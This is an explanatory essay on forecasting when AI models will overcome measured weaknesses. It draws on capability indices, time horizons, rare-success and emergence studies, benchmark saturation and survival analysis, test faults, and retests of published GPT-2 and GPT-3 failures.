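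If models with the same Index of 160 instead score anywhere from 20% to 80% on the task, the average may rise just as fast, but with the same spread a model at 170 could score anywhere from 50% to 94%, even if the Index forecast is exactly right. Benchmarks differ in how closely they follow the Index. When Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models, the correlation with the Index ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. Epoch warns that for some pairs few models have taken both tests, and that a wide range of release dates raises the correlation, because a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 at almost anything.

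The reason scores rise together also matters. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes two possibilities. In the "deep" case, a single underlying ability improves everything, so a neglected weakness should shrink along with the rest. In the "contingent" case, developers work separately on many abilities because customers want them all, and a neglected weakness may remain. It treats a second, weaker pattern in the data as slight evidence for the contingent case. Relative to their general score, Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better on tasks that require a series of actions on a computer and worse on vision and advanced mathematics, which fits what Anthropic was thought to prioritise. The main component explained only about half of the variation in that data. A forecaster who relies on the Index to predict progress on a task should therefore find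 out whether anyone is training models on that kind of task.

Another general measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put it at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March cut recent values by up to 20%. In the January figures, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019–2025. Epoch AI dates this acceleration to October 2024, close to the date of the acceleration in its own Index.

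Time horizons are most useful for predicting when AI will overcome a weakness at long tasks. Going from 16 hours to a 40-hour working week takes 1.3 doublings, or about four months at the faster rate and nine at the slower. But METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached "at least 16 hours", so the starting point of the calculation is uncertain. A model with a 40-hour horizon would also still fail half of tasks that long, so we can infer little from it about when AI could do such work unsupervised.

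### Rare successes

A benchmark score often rests on one attempt at each task, which can hide the difference between a model that rarely succeeds and one that can't succeed at all. Suppose a tester gives two models 50 prompts, with one attempt at each. Model A has a 1% chance of success every time, while Model B has none. Model A will fail all 50 with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, so a leaderboard will probably show 0% for both. If the tester makes 500 attempts instead, Model A has a less than 1% chance of failing them all. No number of failures proves that a model can't succeed, though. After 500 failures, a success rate of up to about 0.6% is still plausible.

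Whether a model sometimes succeeds at a task or never does matters for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model makes many attempts and the successful ones are made more likely. If no attempt succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports tests of four training methods on a task that the model never solved before training. The model didn't learn the task with any of them, although two were designed to reward useful intermediate steps and ran for about five times as long. When the model started with a success rate of about 20%, it learned to solve the task with all the methods tested.

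Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied cases between these extremes by training small language models on puzzles, with attempts arranged in groups. When the right action was rare, a model learned it either everywhere or not at all, depending on the expected number of groups in which that action succeeded. At about 35 such groups, the two outcomes were equally likely. For Model A, with eight attempts per group, 7.7% of groups would contain a success, so reaching 35 would take about 450 groups, or 3,600 attempts. At a success rate of one in 100,000, it would take 3.5 million attempts, and Model B would never reach 35. The figure of 35 comes from models with at most 85 million parameters and changes with the training settings, so it can't be applied directly to a leading model. Still, ordinary training may be enough to overcome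 a weakness when a model succeeds 1% of the time, but not when it succeeds far less often.

An experiment with image models shows how often rare successes come before reliable ones. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning on 398 prompts, with up to 128 attempts each. The trained model solved 20 prompts that the original failed, and failed 3 that the original solved. When the original got 1,024 attempts at those 20 prompts, it solved 10 of them. Most of the other ten combined a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza. A tester who gave the original model 1,024 attempts per prompt could therefore have found about half of the new successes before the training.

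A score of zero can also hide partial success. On one family of programming problems, no attempt passed all the tests, and training that rewarded only full success failed. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a solution that first rewards the share of tests passed and then switches to full success. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps and then rose suddenly. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) examines individual reasoning steps on problems that the original model never got right but sometimes left unfinished. In 56 of the 57 cases checked where a single step decided the answer, the original model had written that step in one of its own attempts. A forecaster who finds no correct answers should therefore look for correct parts before treating the failure as complete.

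In the earlier invented example of quick and stubborn weaknesses, Model A's weakness would have a 59% chance of being overcome within two years and Model B's a 32% chance. The experiments don't give such figures for real weaknesses, but they suggest that the two forecasts should be further apart if developers will train on the task and can check answers automatically, and closer together if nobody is likely to do so.

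### Predicting from very small success rates

Counting rare successes lets researchers see whether they become more common as models grow. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sampled answers until one or two were right, up to about 100,000 attempts. Small models that would normally score zero succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and the success rate rose steadily with size. On several tasks the rate p followed p = exp(−cN^−α), where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants for the task.

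Suppose α is 0.3. A model with a 1% success rate would then reach 10% with ten times as many parameters and 31% with a hundred times as many. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts would reach 0.3% and 5.5% with the same increases. On a leaderboard that rounds to whole numbers, the second model would still score 0% after growing tenfold, even though its success rate had risen 300-fold.

Hu and colleagues used results from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict how well a model with 2.4 billion would perform. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, their best method predicted a score of 5.99%, and the model scored 5.99%. On a task of guessing films from emojis, it predicted 0.31%, and the model scored 0.26%. The larger model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest one used to make the predictions, so these results don't show that the method works for much larger models.

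The rule also failed on five of eight tasks that required a model to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. Success on those five grew faster than the rule predicts, so a forecast based on early results would have been too low. The other three were too hard for the smallest models to give a usable rate. Rising success rates are therefore good evidence of progress even when they are tiny, but a curve fitted to them may underestimate how fast that progress will come.

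### Extra training as an early sign

If a current model fails a task when simply asked, a tester can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuned models begin to succeed earlier in their development than models that only see a few examples in the prompt, and begin even earlier with more training examples. The researchers measured how this starting point changed with the number of examples, then extended the curve back to the few that fit in a prompt to estimate how good a later model must be to succeed without fine-tuning.

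Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks with OpenLLaMA, a series of open models. They fitted the curve using only versions of the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, which performed at or near chance without fine-tuning. The larger models began to succeed close to the predicted point on all four benchmarks. The researchers then withheld more data to see how early they could have made the prediction. It worked for models trained with up to about four times as much computation on school mathematics (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU), but only about twice as much on the other two benchmarks, which test common sense and grammar.

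Erdil assumes that total computation grows 1,000-fold in five years, or about fourfold a year. If training runs grow at the same rate, the method gives six months to a year of warning. Snell and colleagues also tried the method on APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.16%. They predicted that a model trained in the same way would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no such model to test the prediction on.

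The researchers don't know why fine-tuning works as an early sign. It may speed up a change that was coming anyway, or bring out an ability the model already has. They also say it may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as acting as an agent. If a model succeeds after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, forecasters have good reason to raise their estimate that the next generation will overcome the weakness. If fine-tuning fails, the weakness may still be overcome later, since the method can detect only abilities that are fairly close to emerging.

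### Flat curves and sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models' scores would not have predicted it. If many abilities are like this, consistent failure by present models is weak evidence about the next one. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replies that the apparent jump in ability often comes from the scoring rule. For example, if accuracy on each element of a ten-element picture prompt rises smoothly from 60% to 90%, the share of fully correct pictures rises from 0.6% to 35%, which looks like a jump from almost no ability.

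Later work supports part of this reply. Ruan and colleagues point out that a smooth but steep curve looks like a jump when researchers plot only five models, and that they could see the curve with many more. Hu and colleagues agree that better measurement reveals hidden progress. But Snell and colleagues measured the probability a model gave to the right answer, which should have smoothed the curve if the marking rule were the whole cause, and still found that improvement began suddenly on two benchmarks. Hu and colleagues also show mathematically that if every step of a task follows their rule, success on the whole task should improve more slowly than the rule predicts. Multiple steps therefore can't explain why improvement sped up on some tasks.

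Forecasters don't need to settle the debate over what counts as emergent, because both sides accept that an all-or-nothing score can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. A flat score alone should therefore change an estimate very little. It is better evidence that a weakness is hard to overcome when neither partial credit nor the rate of rare successes is improving.

Chance also affects whether a model acquires an ability. Earlier work found that models of the same size may solve a task reliably or fail completely, depending on the random numbers from which training starts. Larger models are more likely to succeed. If 30% of training runs at some size led to the ability, a developer who trained one model would have a 70% chance of seeing complete failure, and repeating the run might be enough to produce the ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse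 Attention Patterns* (2026) builds on this work. Its experiments, on models of up to 410 million parameters, link the jump from failure to success to the moment when a model learns which earlier words to use for the task.

A tester who knows what must develop inside a model can sometimes predict when an ability will suddenly appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studied the ability to continue a repeated sequence, which usually develops after a component that looks at the previous word. Across 30 small models, when this component appeared predicted almost perfectly which models would gain the ability first. The component typically appeared about 15% of the training run before the ability did. However, in an artificial language where looking at the previous word was useful in itself, the component appeared in all ten models that couldn't gain the ability. An internal sign is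 therefore useful only if the forecaster knows what else the ability requires, and nobody knows this for most weaknesses of leading models.

### When larger models do worse

A score that falls as models grow seems to be the worst sign for later models. In 2022 the organisers of a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize asked people to submit tasks on which larger models do worse, and eventually chose eleven. In one task, the question redefines a familiar symbol, for example π as 462, and larger models were more likely to answer using the usual meaning.

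Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, then tested models trained with up to five times as much computation as those in the contest. Scores kept falling on only four of the eleven tasks. On six they fell and then rose again, and on the last they rose throughout. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows a similar recovery on a task in which the model must judge whether a bet was a good decision when its outcome suggests the opposite. Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain a tempting wrong answer, and that medium-sized models have learned enough to be drawn to it, while larger ones can also learn to ignore it.

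Seven of eleven is a high rate of reversal for a fivefold increase in computation, although the sample is small and the contest chose the tasks because scores on them were falling. A forecaster shouldn't assume either that falling scores will keep falling indefinitely or that they will recover. She has more reason to expect a recovery if she can identify the tempting wrong answer and finds that the best models have begun to avoid it.

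Longer reasoning can have a similar effect within a single model. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) describes tasks on which models did worse when they reasoned for longer, including simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details. Claude models became more distracted by the details, while OpenAI's reasoning models resisted them but relied too much on how a problem was framed. The prospect of more reasoning time therefore isn't enough reason to expect a weakness to disappear, though these results concern longer reasoning by the same model and don't show that its successors will do worse.

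### Whether dependability follows

Many weaknesses are failures of consistency, in which a model answers a question correctly but gets it wrong when someone rewords it. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that this problem largely disappears once a model masters a task. They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets, which ranged from judging whether a film review is positive to graduate-level science. Each question had 24 versions, which varied the wording, the number of worked examples, the randomness of the model's answers and the amount of meaningless text or spacing. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

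Across all models and datasets, average accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On the film reviews, accuracy was 95% to 97% and robustness was 81% to 94%. If errors had fallen at random, robustness would have been only 33% to 54%. The team found a similar relation in ToRR, a separate benchmark of questions about tables, where the correlation between performance and robustness was 0.91.

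Robustness above the figure expected from random errors mainly shows that a model's errors are concentrated on particular questions. If a model always gets 97 of 100 questions right and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other three, its accuracy is 97% and its robustness is 100%. A model can also be consistent but mostly wrong. On one ToRR dataset, a small Llama model had a robustness score of 63% and an accuracy of 4%, because ToRR's measure is higher when scores are stable, even if they are low.

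The 92.4% also depends on comparing very easy datasets with very hard ones. Models can differ widely in robustness on the same dataset. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, two OpenAI models were within a percentage point of each other in accuracy, but one was robust on 78% of questions and the other on 56%. The study compares models and tasks at a single point in time and doesn't follow a weakness through several generations, so its prediction that robustness will improve as tasks become easier for models is an inference.

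A forecaster who expects accuracy on a task to approach 100% should usually expect consistency under ordinary rewording to rise too. But even on film reviews, the answers to between 6% and 19% of questions changed in at least one of the 24 versions, which could be too many for an unsupervised system. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues didn't test closed models, strong deliberate attacks or systems that use tools, and they caution against extending the result to these cases. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand someone who is trying to make it fail.

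The table summarises how much each observation should affect a forecast about the next few generations of models.

| Observation of current models | Effect on the estimate | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on the task closely follow the Capabilities Index | Use the trend to set the date | Strong, while the trend holds |
| Scores follow the Index only loosely | Rely less on the trend | Strong reason for a wider range |
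| A few successes in hundreds of attempts | Raise | Strong if developers can mark answers and train on them, otherwise moderate |
| Success after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples | Raise for the next generation | Moderate |
| No success, but correct steps or rising partial credit | Raise slightly | Moderate |
| No success in many attempts and no partial progress | Lower | Moderate for the next generation, weak for later ones |
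| A flat all-or-nothing score | Little change | Weak |
| A score that falls as models grow | Lower for the next generation | Weak |
| Accuracy near 100%, with some sensitivity to wording | Raise for consistency under rewording | Moderate, but weak for deliberate attacks |

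## How long measured weaknesses have lasted

A forecaster needs a base rate before using signs in current models to raise or lower an estimate. The ideal source would be a list of weaknesses, made when people first noticed them, with a date for each one that AI later overcame. Benchmarks are the closest substitute. Most have a release date and a series of scores, and researchers often build them from tasks that models at the time get wrong.

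### Counting saturated benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks, mostly ones that large AI developers use in their own reports. For each benchmark, they measured the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divided it by its standard error, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce on a test of that length. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the result of that division. The index equals 1 when the two scores are the same and approaches 0 as they move apart.

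On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The standard error was 3.4 points, so R was 0.30 and the index was 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

That gives a base rate of 48%, but not for any fixed period, because the benchmarks were between 1 and 114 months old. Among those less than 24 months old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. This trend is not statistically significant, but when the team analysed many properties together, age and the number of questions were the two most consistent predictors of saturation.

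The small difference in saturation between young and old benchmarks is surprising. If every benchmark in the youngest group were exactly two years old, a constant 24% yearly chance of saturation would explain the 42.9% and predict that at least 75% of the oldest group were saturated. The shortfall could arise because some weaknesses are overcome quickly and others slowly. It could also come from the choice of benchmarks, because Akhtar and colleagues left out those without reasonably current results, which would exclude old tests that models had mastered and everyone had stopped using. The old benchmarks were also used on much weaker models in their first years than the new ones were. The study compares tests of different ages at a single point in time, so it can't show how long any of them took to saturate.

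### Saturated tests and unsolved tasks

A benchmark can be saturated even though no model has overcome the weakness it measures. On LiveBench, which its makers update regularly to limit contamination, the top five models were within 1.1 points of one another and the index was 0.99, but they scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, meaning that the best models are indistinguishable but still well short of the maximum. Their index can't separate stagnation from success because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling.

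In an extreme case, the best model might score 0.5% on a new 100-task benchmark and the fifth-best 0.1%. The index would then be 0.97, which counts as very high saturation, although the models fail almost every task.

The index can also be misleadingly low when models have nearly solved a benchmark. If a benchmark has 6,400 questions and its first and fifth models score 94% and 88%, the index is 0.17, which counts as low. This may explain a disagreement about BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks. Akhtar and colleagues list it as unsaturated, while *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), by a team led from Google DeepMind, calls it saturated because the best models score above 90%. Both descriptions can be right if the first and fifth models' scores are still clearly different.

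The count of 29 also depends on a technical choice. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions when they calculate the standard error, so they treat the 500 problems of Math-500 as if there were about 22. Using all 500 would lower the benchmark's index from 0.92 to 0.14. When they used the full number of questions for every benchmark, only 18.3% stayed in the same category out of five, though the ranking hardly changed. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated. A forecaster estimating when a weakness will be overcome should measure how long models took to reach a particular score.

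### Plateaus and sudden rises before 2022

An older study by Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, covers far more tests. It collected results for 3,765 language and computer vision benchmarks from Papers With Code, a public database. Only 51% of them had results from three or more dates. The others have too few results to show whether the weakness lasted or people stopped testing for it.

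Ott and colleagues then sorted curves of the best score over time by shape. They used only curves with at least five points over at least a year, which left 1,079. These came from 654 benchmarks, since some benchmarks have several measures. Of these curves, 460 (43%) rose fairly steadily, 378 (35%) rose early and then levelled off, and 241 (22%) stayed nearly flat before a sharp rise.

Of the 619 curves with a long flat stretch, 39% had a sharp rise after it. Sharp rises after a plateau were therefore common before the current generation of general models. The 39% is not the chance that a flat curve will rise next year, because the curves' shapes don't show how many years the flat stretch lasted.

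The curves that levelled off are harder to interpret. Ott and colleagues say a curve may level off because the technology stopped improving, researchers lost interest, or scores reached the highest level the test allows. Only the first reason suggests that a weakness is hard to overcome, and the shape of a curve doesn't show which reason applies.

### Tasks chosen because models failed them

To get a base rate for weaknesses, it's better to start with a group of failures and follow all of them. BIG-Bench Hard began as such a group. In 2022 Suzgun and colleagues selected its 23 tasks from the more than 200 language tasks in BIG-Bench, choosing those on which no reported model had beaten the average human rater. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists the tasks, which include working out dates, keeping track of objects that people swap and judging whether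 an argument is valid.

By February 2025, at most 28 months after the tasks were selected because models failed them, the best models scored above 90% on average across the set. They could still have done badly on one or two tasks. Guessing also raises the average, because at least seven of the tasks offer only two answers. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* reports that some tasks had shortcuts that let a model find the answer without the intended reasoning.

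The benchmark replaces each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that tests a similar skill. The best model tested averaged 54.2% on the new tasks. The preferred measure is the harmonic mean, a kind of average that a few very low scores pull down sharply, and the best result by that measure was 44.8%. The two measures can be much further apart. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) reports a plain accuracy of 19.1% and a harmonic mean of 4.0% for OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS 20B on the same benchmark.

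Scores on the harder set have also risen substantially. Google reports 74.4% for Gemma 4 31B, an open model that Artificial Analysis (2026) reviewed in April 2026. That score should be compared with 54.2%, since Google's figures appear to be plain averages. Google also reports 19.3% for the earlier Gemma 3 27B, but it ran that model without extended reasoning, so a better model explains only part of the rise to 74.4%. LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* ranks Gemma 4 31B first, but it lists only nine models, and stronger models whose scores haven't been published may do better.

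A more recent group of failures lasted a much shorter time. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes 100 mathematics questions from a workshop, 41 of which no model solved in the first round. Some of these failures were probably close to success, since Claude Opus 4.7, given 20 attempts at each question, solved 44 of the 100 at least once, though only 15% of its attempts were correct. In September 2026, four months after the workshop, the newer models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro each solved 91 of the 100 with one attempt per question.

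Even if GPT-6 Astra solved all 59 of the other questions, it must also have solved at least 32 (78%) of the 41 that no model had solved four months earlier. Some of the gain could come from contamination. The result also depends on the new model chosen, because Gemini 3.8 Flash solved only 41 of the 100 questions. The 41 previously unsolved items were also individual questions, not a whole kind of task.

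### Benchmarks that began near zero

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later. The model then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated.

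The first score was on 50 problems and the second on 43, because Epoch AI published a corrected version of the test in June 2026. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if the share was the same in Tier 4 and the early models had really solved every faulty problem, the starting score would still have been below 50%, so the corrections can't account for most of the rise.

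ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports a best score of 0.50% for the leading models of the time. The foundation's later posts report that Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16% by 24 July and that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

The foundation published a second score for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages its memory. The 62.7% comes from a standard harness that treats every developer's model alike, and the 99.9% from one that uses memory features designed by OpenAI. A forecast about ARC-AGI-3 therefore has to specify the harness.

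Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions from January 2025, still separated models well in Akhtar and colleagues' data from late 2025. The top five were spread over 11.4 points, and the index was only 0.22. The standard error they report implies that the scores ran from about 26% to 38%. Comparisons over time need care here too, because *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports scores for Google's older models from an earlier version of the questions, and for DeepSeek's models from a version without images. Scores also depend on tools. According to Google, Gemma 4 31B gets 19.5% without them and 26.5% when it can search.

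### Cases that are still open

To turn such records into a base rate, a forecaster has to decide what to do with tests that no model has yet passed. If she leaves them out, she counts only the weaknesses that AI has overcome, and the chance of overcoming a weakness looks too high. If she counts them as permanent failures, the chance looks too low, because some of the tests are only a few months old. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while most of the patients are still alive. They count each patient only for the time they followed that patient.

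The next table applies this to six benchmarks. A benchmark counts as passed once a source reports a score of at least 90%. The table includes the first ARC-AGI set, published in 2019, whose puzzles require a model to infer a rule from a few examples. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on this set, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). Models may have passed a benchmark before the date shown for it.

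| Benchmark | Released | Score used | Months followed | Passed 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ARC-AGI set | November 2019 | 97.5%, July 2026 | 80 | Yes |
| BIG-Bench Hard | October 2022 | Over 90%, February 2025 | 28 | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | About 38%, late 2025 | 10 | Open |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | February 2025 | 74.4%, April 2026 | 14 | Open |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 | Yes |
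| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | 6 | Open |

"Open" means that the best score was below 90% when the follow-up ended. A model may have reached 90% on Humanity's Last Exam since then, but the method uses only the ten months for which the result is known and assumes nothing about later months.

The survival table then covers the months in order, using only the benchmarks that were still below 90% and still under observation at each point.

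| Month | Benchmarks under observation | Passed in that month | Follow-up ends | Estimated share still below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 14 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 28 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 37.5% |
| 80 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

At 14 months, one of the four remaining benchmarks passes, which lowers the estimated share that has not passed to 75%. At 28 months, one of the remaining two passes, which halves that share to 37.5%. The estimated chance of passing within 28 months is therefore 62.5%. Leaving out the open cases would give 67%, and counting them as failures would give 33%.

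The choice of harness changes the estimate. If the 99.9% score counts as passing ARC-AGI-3 in month 6, the chance of passing within 14 months rises from 25% to 37.5%.

The same data can be used to estimate the yearly chance that a benchmark is passed. The six benchmarks were observed for a combined 152 months, or 12.7 years, and three were passed. If the chance is constant, that is about 21% a year, but with so few passes, anything from 6% to 46% would be reasonably consistent with the record. The first ARC-AGI set accounts for more than half of the observation time, and without it the estimate is 28%. Six well-known benchmarks are enough to illustrate the method, but a reliable base rate would need dozens, chosen before the forecaster looked at their outcomes.

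The method also assumes that follow-up ends for reasons unrelated to progress, which is doubtful for benchmarks. A developer may stop reporting a test because its models do badly on it, or because they do so well that the result is no longer impressive.

### Weaknesses that the record misses

Every benchmark needs a marking rule, so the record favours weaknesses that are easy to mark. For example, *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) explains that when Suzgun and colleagues selected tasks for BIG-Bench Hard, they dropped those without human scores, those with fewer than 103 examples, and those that needed anything other than multiple choice or an exact match. Tasks such as giving good advice over several months could hardly pass these filters. Developers will also find it hardest to use reinforcement learning on such tasks, since a program can't check the answers. A base rate from benchmarks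 is therefore likely to be too high for a weakness that only people can judge.

Abandoned tests distort the record in a less predictable direction. Half of the benchmarks in Ott and colleagues' collection have results from fewer than three dates. Some of these tests may have been too hard to attract anyone, and others so easy that a second result added nothing. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that current models may already be reliable on older tasks that researchers dropped before anyone had shown that models could do them reliably. If so, AI has overcome some weaknesses without anyone recording it, and a base rate from the surviving benchmarks would underestimate how often such weaknesses are overcome. But if people abandoned a test because nobody cared about the skill, the weakness may remain.

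Researchers use some benchmarks far more than others. Ott and colleagues found that, among the language datasets that entered the database in 2018, the top 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. Akhtar and colleagues mostly required a benchmark to appear in at least five developer reports, so their 48% describes tests that developers were watching and had reason to improve on. Someone forecasting a weakness that no developer measures should use a lower figure.

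Akhtar and colleagues report a finding that seems to count against this. Once they took age into account, benchmarks with more citations or more appearances in developer reports were not significantly more saturated. But nearly all of their benchmarks were already popular, so the result suggests that added popularity makes little difference to a well-known benchmark, and it doesn't show what happens to one that hardly anyone uses.

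Building a hard test from questions that certain models get wrong also distorts measured progress, because those models will have failed some of the questions through bad luck or a quirk. Another model, or even the same one on a second attempt, will then do better without any general progress. This may explain part of the quick early rise in scores on such benchmarks. The effect matters most for a set like the 41 unsolved Leipzig questions, which were grouped only because a few models had failed them.

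### Faults in the test

Sometimes a model fails a test because the test is wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects, and a model must change the code so that it passes a set of automatic checks. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these problems had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. In September 2026 Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

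OpenAI chose problems that models often got wrong, so the 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. This makes the figure more relevant to a forecaster, because those problems look like weaknesses. When models repeatedly failed a problem on this benchmark, the fault was more likely than not in the checks.

The faults affect at least 82 of the 500 problems, so at most 418 (83.6%) have sound checks. A model that solved all 418 would need to pass another 32 to reach 90%. It might pass a few because its correct solution happened to match what the checks expected. But it might also have seen the expected solution in training, in which case a score above 90% would be as much a sign of contamination as of skill. Someone who saw scores level off at around 80% could easily have concluded that the models had reached their limit, when the faulty checks were holding the scores down.

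An apparent weakness can also come from how answers are scored. In *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, the scoring program could not extract an answer from 58.3% of GPT-OSS 20B's responses on BIG-Bench Extra Hard and counted them as wrong. The model's accuracy was 19.1% over all responses but about 46% over those the program could read. The second figure may overstate the model's ability, because the unreadable responses may have been mostly to the hardest problems. Even so, a forecaster who relied on the 19.1% alone could mistake a formatting problem for a severe weakness in reasoning.

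Reading even twenty failed answers would often reveal a problem of this kind. If the test is faulty, it is less likely that scores will reach a high threshold unless someone corrects the test, and more likely that current systems can already do the task.

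## Published failures retested, and a bet on image generation

Critics of AI often publish a model's wrong answers in full, so anyone can give the same prompts to a later model. These retests use far fewer questions than a benchmark, but readers can check every answer, and critics had identified each weakness before the later model was tested. The best-known examples come from the exchange between Alexander and Marcus.

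### Fifteen prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed

In January 2020 Marcus published a list of prompts on which GPT-2 had failed. Each was an unfinished sentence or short passage for the model to continue. One began "I put two trophies on a table, and then add another", and GPT-2 gave the total as five. In June 2022 Alexander gave nine of the prompts to a later version of GPT-3, which gave the total number of trophies as three. It got between five and seven of the nine prompts right, by the count in *My Bet*. Alexander also tried a similar prompt each time to check whether OpenAI had corrected the published one by hand, and found no sign that it had.

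The count is a range because some answers are hard to mark as right or wrong. Marcus expected "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" to continue with "English", and both models wrote "Spanish". Alexander replied that people who grew up in New Jersey rarely announce, in English, that they speak English. When he rewrote the prompt as a statement about someone's first language, GPT-3 answered "English". The model had the knowledge, but it had continued the original prompt as a different kind of text from the one Marcus had in mind.

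Later in 2020 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a similar list for the first GPT-3. Alexander retested six of these prompts on the later version and scored it 4.5 out of 6. In one prompt, someone with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. The first GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead." The later version had the drinker take a sip to find out whether the grape juice had spoiled the taste. Alexander gave half a mark for the answer to a prompt about a lawyer with stained trousers who considers wearing a bathing suit to court. The later version still had him wear it to court, but added that this would not normally be appropriate. Marcus counts the same answer as a lasting failure.

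In 2023 a reader of Alexander's post gave GPT-4 all 15 prompts, told it to keep its answers short, and reported that it got every one right. The reader also reworded a couple of them, and GPT-4 did just as well. By this count, each failure disappeared within little more than three years of publication. One prompt, about two girls choosing a present for a boy who already has a top, was a puzzle that the AI researcher Eugene Charniak wrote in 1972.

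### Why retesting only the failures misleads

Davis objected that Alexander had tested only prompts the old version got wrong, so the newer version could only match or beat it. Alexander would not have noticed any backsliding, Davis's term for starting to fail prompts that the old version answered correctly.

As with benchmarks built from questions that models failed, this method can make a model look better when it hasn't changed. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 prompts correctly on each attempt. On the first day it gets about 50 wrong, and a critic publishes those 50. A year later, a tester gives them to the same model under a new name, and it gets about 25 right. Its score on the published list has risen from 0% to 50%. If the tester had also repeated the other 50 prompts, the model would have got about 25 of those wrong, and the total number correct would have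 stayed near 50.

The illusion is smaller when answers are more stable. If the model always gets 40 of the prompts right, always gets 40 wrong and has an even chance on the other 20, the first run still produces about 50 failures. But only about ten of those come from the uncertain prompts, so retesting the 50 failures would produce about five successes, raising the success rate on those prompts from 0% to about 10%.

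Whether chance could explain Alexander's result therefore depends on how stable GPT-3's answers were. If each of the six failed prompts had a 50% chance of being answered correctly on a second attempt, an unimproved model would get at least four right 34% of the time. If each had a 10% chance, as in the more stable example, that would happen about once in 800 retests. Chance is a much worse explanation of GPT-4's result. Even if each prompt had a 50% chance, an unimproved model would get all 15 right about once in 33,000 retests.

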